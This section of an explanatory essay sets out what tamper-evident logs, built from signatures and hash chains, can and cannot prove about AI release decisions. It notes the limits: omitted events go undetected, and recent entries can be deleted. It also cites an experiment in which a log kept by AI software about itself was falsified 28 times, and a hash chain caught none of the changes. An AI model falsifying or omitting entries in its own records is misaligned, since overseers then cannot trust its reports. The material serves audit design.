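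### What a tamper-evident log proves

Two separate stops are effective only if the people who want a launch cannot rewrite the record of a refusal. A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible, usually by combining digital signatures with a hash chain. A digital signature shows that somebody with a particular private key approved an exact text. A hash chain gives each entry a short fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint.

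Suppose entry 41 records that reviewers refused a model by five votes to three. If somebody later changes "refused" to "approved", the fingerprint of entry 41 no longer matches the copy stored in entry 42. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so an outsider needs to hold a copy of a recent one. The company could still keep the reviewers' discussion private, because the fingerprint doesn't reveal the text.

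The technology already exists. *AIREP* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, which publishes logs of the certificates that identify websites, and Sigstore, which does something similar for software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) uses secure hardware to let an outsider check that a computer loaded the approved model. A regulator could use a similar method to check that a company is running the version its reviewers approved.

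| Claim about a release | What a signed, chained log can prove |
|---|---|
| The compliance officer approved this version | Somebody with the officer's key signed a record that identifies it |
| Nobody has changed the record since | Yes, if an outsider holds a later fingerprint |
| The log includes every release | No |
| The reviewers had accurate test results | No, only which results they had, if the record includes a fingerprint of the file |
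| The reviewers decided freely and for good reasons | No |

The third row shows the most important limit. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) formally proves that signatures and hash chains can't establish that an audited company did nothing wrong, because leaving out an event doesn't change the company's other entries. It also cites an experiment in which researchers tampered 28 times with a log that AI software kept about itself, by leaving out events or adding false entries. A hash chain detected none of the changes, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. For model releases, the outside record could be an independent list of the models in use, like the one that would have exposed Microsoft's test in India.

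The chain in *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, detects changed or reordered log entries, but it doesn't detect when the latest entries, or all of them, have been deleted. A company with a log like that could delete a recent refusal and still pass the check. An outsider who had received a fingerprint of the log after the refusal would notice that the log had become shorter.

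A complete and unaltered log can still contain too little. *Brain API* (2026) compared a plain log of accepted and rejected software requests with a fuller record of each decision. An auditor could answer two of six questions with the plain log and all six with the fuller record. The fuller record's designers also chose the questions, which favours their record, and they re-checked only ten decisions. But one question the auditor could not answer from the plain log, what other options were available, matters for any release. If reviewers approve a public launch, the record should show whether they considered a smaller one and why they rejected it.
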